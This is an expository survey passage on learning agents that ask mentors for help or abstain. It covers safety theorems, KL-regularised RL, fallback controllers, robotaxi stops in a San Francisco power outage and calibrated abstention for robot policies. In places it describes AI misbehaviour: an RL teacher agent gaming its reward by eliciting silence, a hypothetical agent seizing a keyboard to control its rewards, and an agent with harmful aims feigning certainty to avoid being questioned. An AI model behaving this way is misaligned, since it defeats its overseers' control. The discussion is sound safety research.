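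Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L = 1$. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent guesses there and is wrong about 450,000 times. The average risk per wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, but together the wrong guesses leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent that never asked would survive at least 60 percent of the time. The construction therefore needs many more sections than questions, but many fewer than steps.

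### Spot checks and unfamiliar states

The construction works because the mentor may follow a separate rule in every section. Plaut, Zhu and Russell obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. They assume either that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and no set of inputs is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under a reference distribution.

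For two actions, their algorithm first replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it and gives each policy the same weight. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action this policy proposes.
2. With a fixed small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
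3. It also asks if its records contain no sufficiently similar input on which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If it hasn't asked, it takes the proposed action.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Suppose the robot is about to lift a 50-kilogram crate that the mentor would leave alone. It lifts without asking only if the mentor has lifted a crate of almost the same weight. In that case, by local generalization, lifting the crate is almost as safe as leaving it.

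If an input consists of $n$ numbers, regret falls like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. The algorithm has to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones, but it doesn't require the value of $L$.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2025 paper extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes in which the agent earns rewards, actions may be irreversible, and the agent never gets a reset. The paper does this through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

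Suppose a robot runs for 100 million steps with a mentor who follows one of 32 known policies. The robot's state is a single number between 0 and 1, it has two actions, and $L = 1$.

The first reduction starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. The learner follows the majority of the policies that still fit the actions it has seen. Each mistake rules out at least half of these policies, so it makes at most five mistakes. If the learner sees the mentor's action on only a random 1 percent of steps, it takes about 100 times as long to notice each error, so it makes at most 500 mistakes on average.

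The second reduction adds the similarity check. If the robot asks whenever the nearest relevant record is more than 0.0001 away, each remaining mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is therefore at most 5 percentage points. The random checks account for about a million questions, and the similarity check adds roughly 20,000 more.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its behavior can't depend on them, so the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of reaching particular states. If the mentor's actions in similar states also lead to similar distributions of next states, each mistake has at most a 0.0001 chance of sending the robot somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. With at least 95 percent probability,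 the robot's run can then be matched state for state with one of the mentor's. Otherwise, the robot could lose its entire reward, so its expected reward is at most about 5 million points below the mentor's, out of a possible 100 million.

In the proof, Plaut and colleagues divide regret into a part that comes from being in worse states than the mentor and a part that comes from choosing worse actions in those states. They compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven adds to its regret on every later step.

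### How the cost grows with the number of dimensions

For a state described by $n$ numbers, both the total regret and the number of questions grow like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors. Average regret per step therefore falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Increase in steps for a tenfold fall in average regret | Share of steps with a question in a billion-step run, before other factors |
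|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | $10^{4}$ | 0.6% |
| 2 | 5/6 | $10^{6}$ | 3% |
| 5 | 11/12 | $10^{12}$ | 18% |
| 10 | 21/22 | $10^{22}$ | 39% |

With ten dimensions, average regret falls like $T^{-1/22}$, so reducing it tenfold takes $10^{22}$ times as many steps. At 1,000 decisions a second, even $10^{22}$ steps would take about 300 billion years. A camera image has thousands of dimensions unless something compresses it first.

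This exponent comes from covering a continuous space with examples, not from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for agents that can recover from every error. The agent might need to request far fewer examples if it started with a large set of the mentor's recordings. The proof shows that an agent can in principle learn safely and become independent, but it doesn't give builders a usable schedule for a complex robot.

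The other assumptions are also demanding. The agent must observe its whole state and measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs. If the policy class has only a finite VC dimension, the next state must also be partly random. A robot whose actions fully determine where it ends up satisfies this condition only if it can reach a limited number of places.

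### Pessimism as a reason to ask

A Bayesian agent doesn't need a measure of similarity. It keeps a list of world-models, gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines this with worst-case planning. The agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

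To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its current beliefs and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the ramp example, the ramp has a worst-case value of zero as long as a world with a pit is among the top models, so the robot won't choose the ramp itself but may let the mentor choose.

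Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove that it probably won't be the first to cause an unprecedented event $E$, even if nobody has told it that $E$ is bad. For every true world $\mu$, the agent also considers a variant $\mu_E$ that is identical until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can count against this variant more than against $\mu$ before $E$ happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps planning for it. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the variant's prior probability, the agent never causes $E$ first with probability at least

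$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

This requires extreme pessimism. If the variant starts with a probability of one in a million, 95 percent confidence requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999995. The protection also ends once the mentor has caused the event. If the mentor drives over a wet ramp once without harm, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid wet ramps.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But their performance results don't establish how long learning takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post explaining the paper, Cohen adds that it is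 unclear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough to be trusted. Rohin Shah comments there that such an agent might end up always deferring.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy obtains finite bounds by assuming much more about the mentor, whom she calls an advisor. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, takes an optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$. The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which combines a model of the world with a model of the advisor, and one of them must be true.

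The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it asks the advisor. The agent learns from what the advisor does. If the advisor takes the ramp, the agent rules out the hypothesis that the ramp leads to a pit. If the advisor keeps walking past the ramp, the agent considers it less likely to be the best route, since the advisor would sometimes take the best route. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability becomes very low, because otherwise it could never take a calculated risk.

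Unlike Plaut's agent, Kosoy's can approach the best possible performance even if the advisor usually chooses poorly among the safe actions. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough.

Her bound on regret, as a share of the maximum reward, falls with the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes a horizon 10,000 times as long, regardless of how many numbers describe a state. The bound also depends heavily on the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and all other factors left out, reducing the worst-case bound to 10 percent takes a horizon of $10^{16}$ steps. The number of states must also be finite, and nobody has a list of 100 hypotheses that is certain to include a correct description of the real world.

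### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Developers of language models commonly limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from a base policy that imitates people. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average evidence that the new policy rather than the base policy chose the actions. If the base policy gives an action probability $p$, making that action certain produces a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$, measured in nats.

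*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this limit may fail in new situations. A careful Bayesian imitator that has never seen people in a flooded warehouse can't rule out that they would behave strangely there. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to some simple, harmful pattern of behavior, adopting that pattern adds only about 6.9 nats to an agent's divergence from the imitator. This increase occurs only once, because the hypothesis that predicts the first strange action also predicts the rest. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy with nearly maximal reward stays close to the imitator, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

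An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of this argument. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Under limits of 10 and 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say little or nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A second language model preferred the original teacher in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89 percent with the 20-nat agent. The experiment supports the claim that agents exploit simple behaviors that an imitator fails to rule out, though the behavior in this case was far from catastrophic.

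Their remedy is to limit how far the agent can depart from a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If one model gives left 90 percent and right 10 percent, and another gives left 60 percent and right 40 percent, the imitator has a 60 percent chance of going left, a 10 percent chance of going right and a 30 percent chance of asking for help.

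If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so an agent that stays within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. If the person would never take an action, the agent can't take it either. The protection is weaker for actions that are merely unlikely. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million accident to about 76 percent.

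In a simulation with about half a million possible models, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agent's demanding clients. Over 20 runs, it asked the mentor an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Only three steps in eight involved a request, so it asked on about 4 percent of requests. The theorem gives a far weaker guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, it bounds the sum of the cubed asking probabilities by about $2\times10^{50}$, although that sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length.

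No one has a tractable version of this imitator for large models. Cohen and his co-authors suggest approximating it with several models at once, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible unless there is good reason to believe the models cover every important possibility. They also acknowledge that keeping an agent close to human behavior limits how far it can surpass people. An agent limited to steps a person might take can't cure a disease by a method no person would try.

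The four approaches place their assumptions in different places:

| Approach | Prior knowledge | Mentor | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A learnable class that contains the mentor's policy, and a perfect measure of similarity | Follows a fixed policy, which the agent can match but not surpass under the theorem | Expensive for large policy classes |
| Cohen and Hutter | A countable set of models that contains the true world and the mentor's policy | Must not cause the catastrophe first | Intractable except for very simple sets |
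| Kosoy | A finite list that contains the true world and advisor | Avoids every trap and sometimes acts optimally | Manageable for short lists |
| Cohen and colleagues | A countable set that contains the person's policy, and an estimate of that policy's prior probability | May act at random but must answer throughout | No tractable version for large models |

### Whether supervisors can keep up

All these theorems assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. People may be too slow and too few for that. Suppose one person needs 30 seconds per answer and supervises 100 robots that each make ten decisions a second. The person can answer each robot only once every 50 minutes, or once in 30,000 decisions. The robot in the one-dimensional example asked once in 100 decisions, which is 300 times as often as this person could answer.

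Plaut replies in his agenda that asking for help makes supervision scale better than watching every action, because people deal only with the cases that agents flag. Agents should also do something safe while they wait. He doesn't think replacing the person with another AI system solves the problem, because that system might also generalize wrongly.

This reply is right about the comparison with constant supervision, but the theorems don't show that the remaining load is manageable. With the settings in the 2025 paper, even the one-dimensional robot's builders would have to plan for a run of about $8\times10^{17}$ steps to get its questions down to one in 30,000 steps. Questions can also bunch together, as a KWIK learner's abstentions can. If a pipe bursts, all 100 robots may enter an unfamiliar state at once, and the last one would wait 50 minutes for an answer. Sharing answers among the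 robots would help, but each robot would still depend on its fallback action while it waits, as does any agent without a mentor.

### Whether an agent with bad aims would ask

An agent with harmful goals could claim to be certain so that nobody interferes. To address this, Plaut proposes making agents uncertain about their objective during training, and he cites his theorems with mentors as a concrete example. In those theorems, the agent sees no rewards, so it can learn what to do only from the mentor.

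Cohen's forum post describes a similar incentive for the pessimistic agent. Suppose an agent thinks its rewards might depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An ordinary agent that finds the second explanation likely enough would seize control of the keyboard if it could. A pessimistic agent that still takes the first explanation seriously would give this plan a low worst-case value, because under that explanation a takeover would leave the operators dissatisfied and the rewards low.

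Both arguments depend on the agent remaining uncertain. If training has left it confident that only the keys matter, pessimism gives it no reason to hold back, and it expects to learn nothing by asking. Plaut's algorithm has some protection against misplaced confidence because it asks partly at random and partly according to a fixed similarity rule, whatever the current policy proposes. In a neural network that learns when to ask, the same training that produced the wrong goal could also have taught it not to ask. Builders who worry about this can keep the random checks outside the network, where the agent's estimate of its certainty can't affect them.

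## When stopping is itself dangerous

Most of the theory assumes that an agent's fallback action is safe. Liaw and Plaut (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Learning When Not to Learn*, where abstaining always yields a reward of exactly 0, while acting can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

### A model in which abstaining always pays zero

The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions. In each of $T$ rounds, it observes an input of $n$ numbers and either commits, which means following the policy, or abstains. The origin represents the most familiar input, and distance from it measures unfamiliarity. The reward for committing is at most 1, is positive at the origin, and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent observes a noisy reward when it commits and gets no feedback when it abstains. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always making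 the better choice.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, then for some reward function any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms do commit in the first round, because they begin by trying every action. But if every input lies at distance $T$, even a cautious algorithm can't guarantee that average regret per round approaches zero, because a single trial might lose about $LT$ and never trying might forgo a reward of 1 in every round.

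Their algorithm explores only near the origin:

1. It defines a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ and divides it into bins of width $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. If an input falls outside these bins, it abstains.
3. If the input's bin has proved harmful, it also abstains. The test is $\hat\mu+\gamma+L\sqrt{n}\,w<0$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average reward observed in the bin, $\gamma$ allows for noise and the last term allows for variation within the bin.
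4. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

Inside the trusted region, the agent commits until the data show that committing loses on average, whereas the strict agreement rule abstains until the data prove an answer correct. Suppose $n = 1$, $L = 1$ and $T$ is a million. The trusted region then extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,760 bins. A mistake inside it can't lose much more than 13.8, but the agent will commit at least once in every bin it visits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 115 trials to rule out committing in a bin where it loses 1 on average.

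The expected regret is at most on the order of

$$T^{\,1-1/(n+2)}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2+L)\;+\;qT,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $q$ is the probability that an input lies at least $\ln T$ from the origin. The second term is the price of never testing remote inputs, each of which could have paid up to 1. For inputs from a standard Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, about 4.6 percent lie outside the region when $T$ is a million. Squaring the number of rounds only halves that share. The first term is also large in practice. With $L=\sigma=1$ and the constant left out, it takes about 500 million rounds to fall below $T$, the most that an agent could lose by always abstaining.

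In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, Liaw and Plaut found that a standard optimistic algorithm failed on inputs drawn from a Cauchy distribution, while their own algorithm kept regret down by abstaining on remote inputs.

The theorem also assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so when an agent declines an input, whatever it left unfinished has no effect on the next one. Liaw and Plaut leave dependent inputs and inescapable traps to future work.

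### Three agents that can't simply stop

A car that stops in the middle of a junction is still there a second later, with the cross traffic closer. Its next input depends on where it stopped, and stopping may cause a collision.

If the warehouse robot abstains while holding a crate over an aisle and its fallback is to cut power to the gripper, the crate falls. Continuing to hold the crate is safer, but only until the motor overheats or the battery runs out.

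A software agent moving customer records into a new format might delete an old record, find that it doesn't understand a field in the new format, and stop, leaving the customer with no record. If it wrote and checked the new record before deleting the old one, it could stop at any point without losing data. Many databases offer a more general remedy, the transaction, which undoes all the steps if one doesn't finish. But a database can't undo a payment or an email to a stranger, so an agent that acts first and abstains afterwards, as some language-model agents do in tests, may abstain too late.

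Switched regret does count costs that arise after an agent abstains, but it assumes that an expert takes over immediately.

### Abstaining while a safe fallback is within reach

Abstaining is safe only if the agent does it while its fallback can still succeed. Let $G$ be the states in which the system can rest without causing harm, such as a parked car or a crate on the floor. For a given backup controller, let $R$ be the states from which it reaches $G$ without harm under every disturbance the builders allow for. The agent may take an action only if every possible next state is in $R$. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over at once.

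An agent that starts in $R$ and follows this rule always has a safe way to stop, since each permitted action leads to another state in $R$. Engineers can compute $R$ by working backward from $G$, a method called reachability analysis. The viability kernel, a related set from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids harm forever. $R$ may be much smaller than the kernel because it relies on a single controller, but a simple controller is easier to verify.

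The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to control software. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simple, verified backup before the system leaves $R$. Only the backup and the switch need a proof, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody can verify. Even if the network is confidently wrong and doesn't trigger its own abstention rule, the switch still works because it checks where the action could lead, regardless of the network's confidence.

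For a car approaching a junction, braking distance determines the boundary of $R$. At speed $v$, with a delay of $t$ seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of $a$, the car needs

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

meters to stop. At 15 meters per second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 meters per second squared, this is 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 meters. If the car becomes uncertain 40 meters from the junction, it can stop before the line. If it becomes uncertain at 20 meters, braking will leave it about 6 meters past the line, in the path of cross traffic. *A System's Perspective* treats the same problem at a pedestrian crossing: *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls for an explicit boundary, in distance and speed, between states where the car can still meet its safety goal and states where it can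 only limit the damage.

Once the car can no longer stop before the line, its only safe fallback may be to drive through and stop on the far side. If the junction is 20 meters wide and the car 5 meters long, that means driving another 45 meters, which takes three seconds. A car that makes ten decisions a second has to make 30 correct decisions in that time without abstaining. If its abstention rule triggers on 1 percent of decisions, independently, it will trigger at least once in 26 percent of such crossings. So before the car passes the last point where it can stop, it has to judge whether it will still recognize its surroundings three seconds later.

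Keeping a fallback available also reduces performance. If fog limits visibility to 20 meters and the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see, it can go no faster than about 13 meters per second. If ice reduces its deceleration to 2 meters per second squared, the limit drops to 8 meters per second.

The proof can also fail on ice. If the switch is set for a dry road and starts braking 26 meters from the line, the car will still be moving at about 12 meters per second when it enters the junction. The proof covers only the disturbances included in its assumptions, so a verified backup controller can fail under unfamiliar dynamics, just as a learner can fail when the correct hypothesis is missing. Builders can assume the worst plausible grip everywhere, but the car will then drive very slowly on dry roads too.

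### The minimal risk condition

Under standards for automated driving, a vehicle that can't continue should reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The same paper distinguishes it from a safe state, which must not pose an unreasonable risk. A car stopped in a tunnel may have taken the least risky option available and still be in serious danger. The paper proposes setting the conditions in which a remotely driven vehicle may operate according to its ability to reach a minimal risk condition.

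*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines the rules of the European Union, Germany and Switzerland, along with international standards. It finds that these require a car to stop when its system fails or reaches its limits, but give little guidance on how a stranded car should rejoin traffic or leave the road. The paper lists nearly 30 reasons a car might have to stop, from flash ice to a lost radio connection. One ISO standard requires human involvement before any car resumes its journey, so every stop adds to someone's workload.

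UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. During the drafting, SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) noted that manufacturers would have to report when a car failed to reach what the drafters called a "mitigated risk condition", but not when it reached that condition in an unsafe place. Under such reporting, a car that stops on a railway crossing could count as a success.

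*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles stopping in the wrong place. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't clear the road. During a 2024 storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. Because these cases were selected, they can't show how often stopping does harm or how many crashes it prevents. They show that the harm often falls on people outside the car, who aren't counted in a measure of the car's own crash risk.

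### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car sometimes waited for a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

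Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, someone had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, and at about 5:55 the company suspended its service.

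*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews. Seven incidents blocked transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, but the city's records show at least four such incidents. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Halting a whole fleet is a kind of abstention, and it works only if the cars can get off the road.

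A rule that makes cars wait for remote confirmation can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Waiting for confirmation may do little harm when one car is confused but be dangerous for a fleet, because the same event can confuse hundreds of cars at once. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), called the episode a failure of operational management and not of the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a law school center, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first.

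Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors doubted that its promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They must also report immobilized vehicles. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, 2026). The Utilities Commission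 asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during operational disruptions and approved a large expansion of its service in August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the outage in a protest, but commission staff set the protest aside because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

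Under these rules, a stopped car is a hazard that someone has to clear. But an order to leave a zone within two minutes only works if the cars can still drive, and a car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal may not be able to leave until someone responds.

### Why one threshold no longer suffices

Under Chow's rule, a cost of abstaining that depends on the state calls for a threshold that does too. Suppose an error costs a car 100, waiting before a junction costs 1 and waiting inside it costs 50. The car should have 99 percent confidence to enter, but only 50 percent to keep going once it is inside. If it is 90 percent confident in both places, and both situations are equally common, it has four options:

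| Rule | Expected cost before the junction | Expected cost inside | Sum | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in both places | 1 | 50 | 51 | 0% | none |
| Go in both places | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Wait before, go inside | 1 | 10 | 11 | 50% | 10% |
| Go before, wait inside | 10 | 50 | 60 | 50% | 10% |

A single threshold allows only the first two rules, and both are worse than waiting before the junction but continuing once inside it. The last two rules have the same coverage and selective error, but one incurs more than five times the loss of the other, so a builder can't choose between them using the curve of selective error against coverage. A bound on false abstentions has the same weakness, because it counts a stop at the curb and a stop on a railway crossing equally. An attacker who can force an agent to abstain may also be able to choose where it does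 so.

An agent must also consider how its next action changes the cost of abstaining later. Let $B(x)$ be the expected cost of handing control to the backup in state $x$, and let $c(x,a)$ be the immediate expected cost of action $a$. The lowest achievable expected cost is then

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{B(x),\ \min_a\big(c(x,a)+E[V(x')]\big)\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The agent should abstain when $B(x)$ is the smaller term. In Liaw and Plaut's model, $B(x)$ is always zero and no action affects the next input, so the agent only has to ask whether committing now pays more than nothing.

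In the earlier warehouse example, a call carried a penalty of 2 with the crate on the floor and 60 with it over an aisle. If the robot has a 10 percent chance of having to call halfway across, starting adds 6 to the expected penalty, compared with 2 for calling first. The robot should therefore call before lifting, even if the lift itself is certain to succeed. Starting can be worthwhile only if the chance of a call on the way is below about 3 percent.

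This calculation requires the agent to have an estimate of the harm abstaining would cause in states it may not recognize, including states it has never reached. Trial and error is a poor way to get one, since a car would have to stop in a junction to measure the harm of stopping there. Builders have to supply these estimates in advance or, as in the Simplex architecture, keep the agent out of states where they can't be sure the fallback is safe.

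## Calibrated uncertainty thresholds on neural-network policies

A safe fallback helps only if the agent notices in time that it needs one. Nobody can list a large neural network's version space, so builders compute an uncertainty score from the one network they trained and let the agent act only when the score is below a threshold. They set the threshold using held-out cases with known outcomes, because they lack the true probabilities that Chow's rule requires.

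### A threshold from 100 lifts

Suppose a network gives each crate a risk score between 0 and 1. Engineers have the warehouse robot lift 100 crates that were not used in training, whatever their scores, and 12 of the lifts fail. They want at most 5 percent of future crates to end in a failed lift, so they set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among the 12 failures and let the robot lift only crates that score below it.

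A new crate can now cause a failed lift only if it is among the five lowest-scoring failures of all 101 crates. If each of the 101 is equally likely to be the new one, the probability of this is at most 5/101, or 4.95 percent. With $n$ calibration cases and a target of $\varepsilon$, the engineers use the $k$-th lowest failure, where $k$ is $\varepsilon(n+1)$ rounded down, and

$$\Pr[\text{the agent acts and fails}]\ \le\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

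If $k$ is zero, the agent must abstain on everything. To avoid this, a 5 percent target needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a target of one in 1,000 needs at least 999. This method is a simple case of conformal risk control, which grew out of the conformal prediction methods of Vladimir Vovk and colleagues.

The argument doesn't require a hypothesis class or realizability, and it holds even if the score is a random number. In that case, the fifth lowest of the 12 failures has an average score of about 0.38, so the robot lifts about 38 percent of crates. Since it picks them at random, 12 percent of its lifts still fail. It meets the bound only because it lifts fewer crates, which reduces these failures to 4.6 percent of all crates.

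Limiting selective error takes a stricter test. If selective error were 5 percent, 45 independent lifts would all succeed less than 10 percent of the time. So if the engineers fix a threshold in advance and all 45 lifts succeed, they can conclude with 90 percent confidence that selective error is at most 5 percent. With one failure they need 77 lifts, and with two they need 105, which is more than their whole calibration set. To choose among several thresholds, they can test them from the strictest to the most permissive and stop at the first that fails. This is one of a family of procedures called Learn-then-Test.

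### What exchangeability requires of an agent

The 5/101 calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping a calibration case with a deployment case would not change their joint distribution. The test for selective error makes the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Neither method's guarantee holds for a customer whose crates differ from the 100 in the calibration set.

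Even without new customers, an agent's data can easily violate exchangeability. A hundred camera images from one delivery share the same floor, lighting and crate, so an image from tomorrow's delivery is not interchangeable with them. Engineers can treat each delivery as one case, but then they need 100 deliveries to get 100 cases.

Counting whole deliveries also accounts for the agent's influence on its own inputs, provided that an abstention ends the delivery. Until the robot abstains, the delivery unfolds exactly as it would have without a threshold, so recordings made without one are valid for calibration. The guarantee no longer applies if a person helps and the robot then continues the delivery.

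*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early example in robotics. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability, and a calibrated threshold determines which to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person. If the robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should keep both options and ask. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences.

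Later research has moved from choosing among written plans to monitoring the robot's movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a fast detector of erratic movement with a slower one that checks whether the robot is making progress. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), a paper on when to query an expert, cites failure detectors for several kinds of robot policy and a method that uses conformal prediction to control expert queries.

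### A robot policy outside its calibrated range

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Developers often have it generate several candidate actions and execute the one that a separate scoring model rates highest, but this doesn't help when all the candidates are unsafe. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds the option to abstain. It trains a small network to predict whether the chosen action will exceed a force limit, then calibrates a threshold on the network's output.

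Singh and colleagues tested the method in simulation on ten pick-and-place tasks, with eight candidates per decision. Without abstention, 8.6 percent of actions were unsafe. If every action above 50 newtons had counted as unsafe, the figure would have been 45 percent, because even expert demonstrations exceeded that limit in 92 percent of runs with butter. Singh and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each task, based on the forces that experts used.

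With a 5 percent target, they repeated the calibration on 500 random splits of the data and then tested the thresholds under changed conditions:

| Test condition | Median share of executed actions that were unsafe | Splits that met the 5% target | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Temperature setting doubled | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| New objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
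| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Action noise of 0.25, calibrated up to 0.20 | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

The median unsafe share stayed below 5 percent under three of the shifts, although no theorem covers them. It started at 2.7 percent, so it could rise without reaching 5 percent. When the noise left the calibrated range, the unsafe share more than tripled and coverage increased, so the robot abstained less often as its actions became more dangerous. The median rose gradually, to 5.4 percent at a noise level of 0.21 and 11.2 percent at 0.30.

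Two scores that take less compute, the policy's own confidence and the disagreement among its eight candidate actions, failed even without a shift. Thresholds on them met the target on only 15 and 12 percent of splits, respectively. The candidates came from adding random noise to a single action, so both scores measured the noise. Each had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise level and almost none with unsafe actions. Both scores became somewhat informative when the candidates came from the policy's own randomness. Disagreement among outputs may therefore reflect only the method used to generate them, whereas disagreement within a version space reflects what the data leave undecided.

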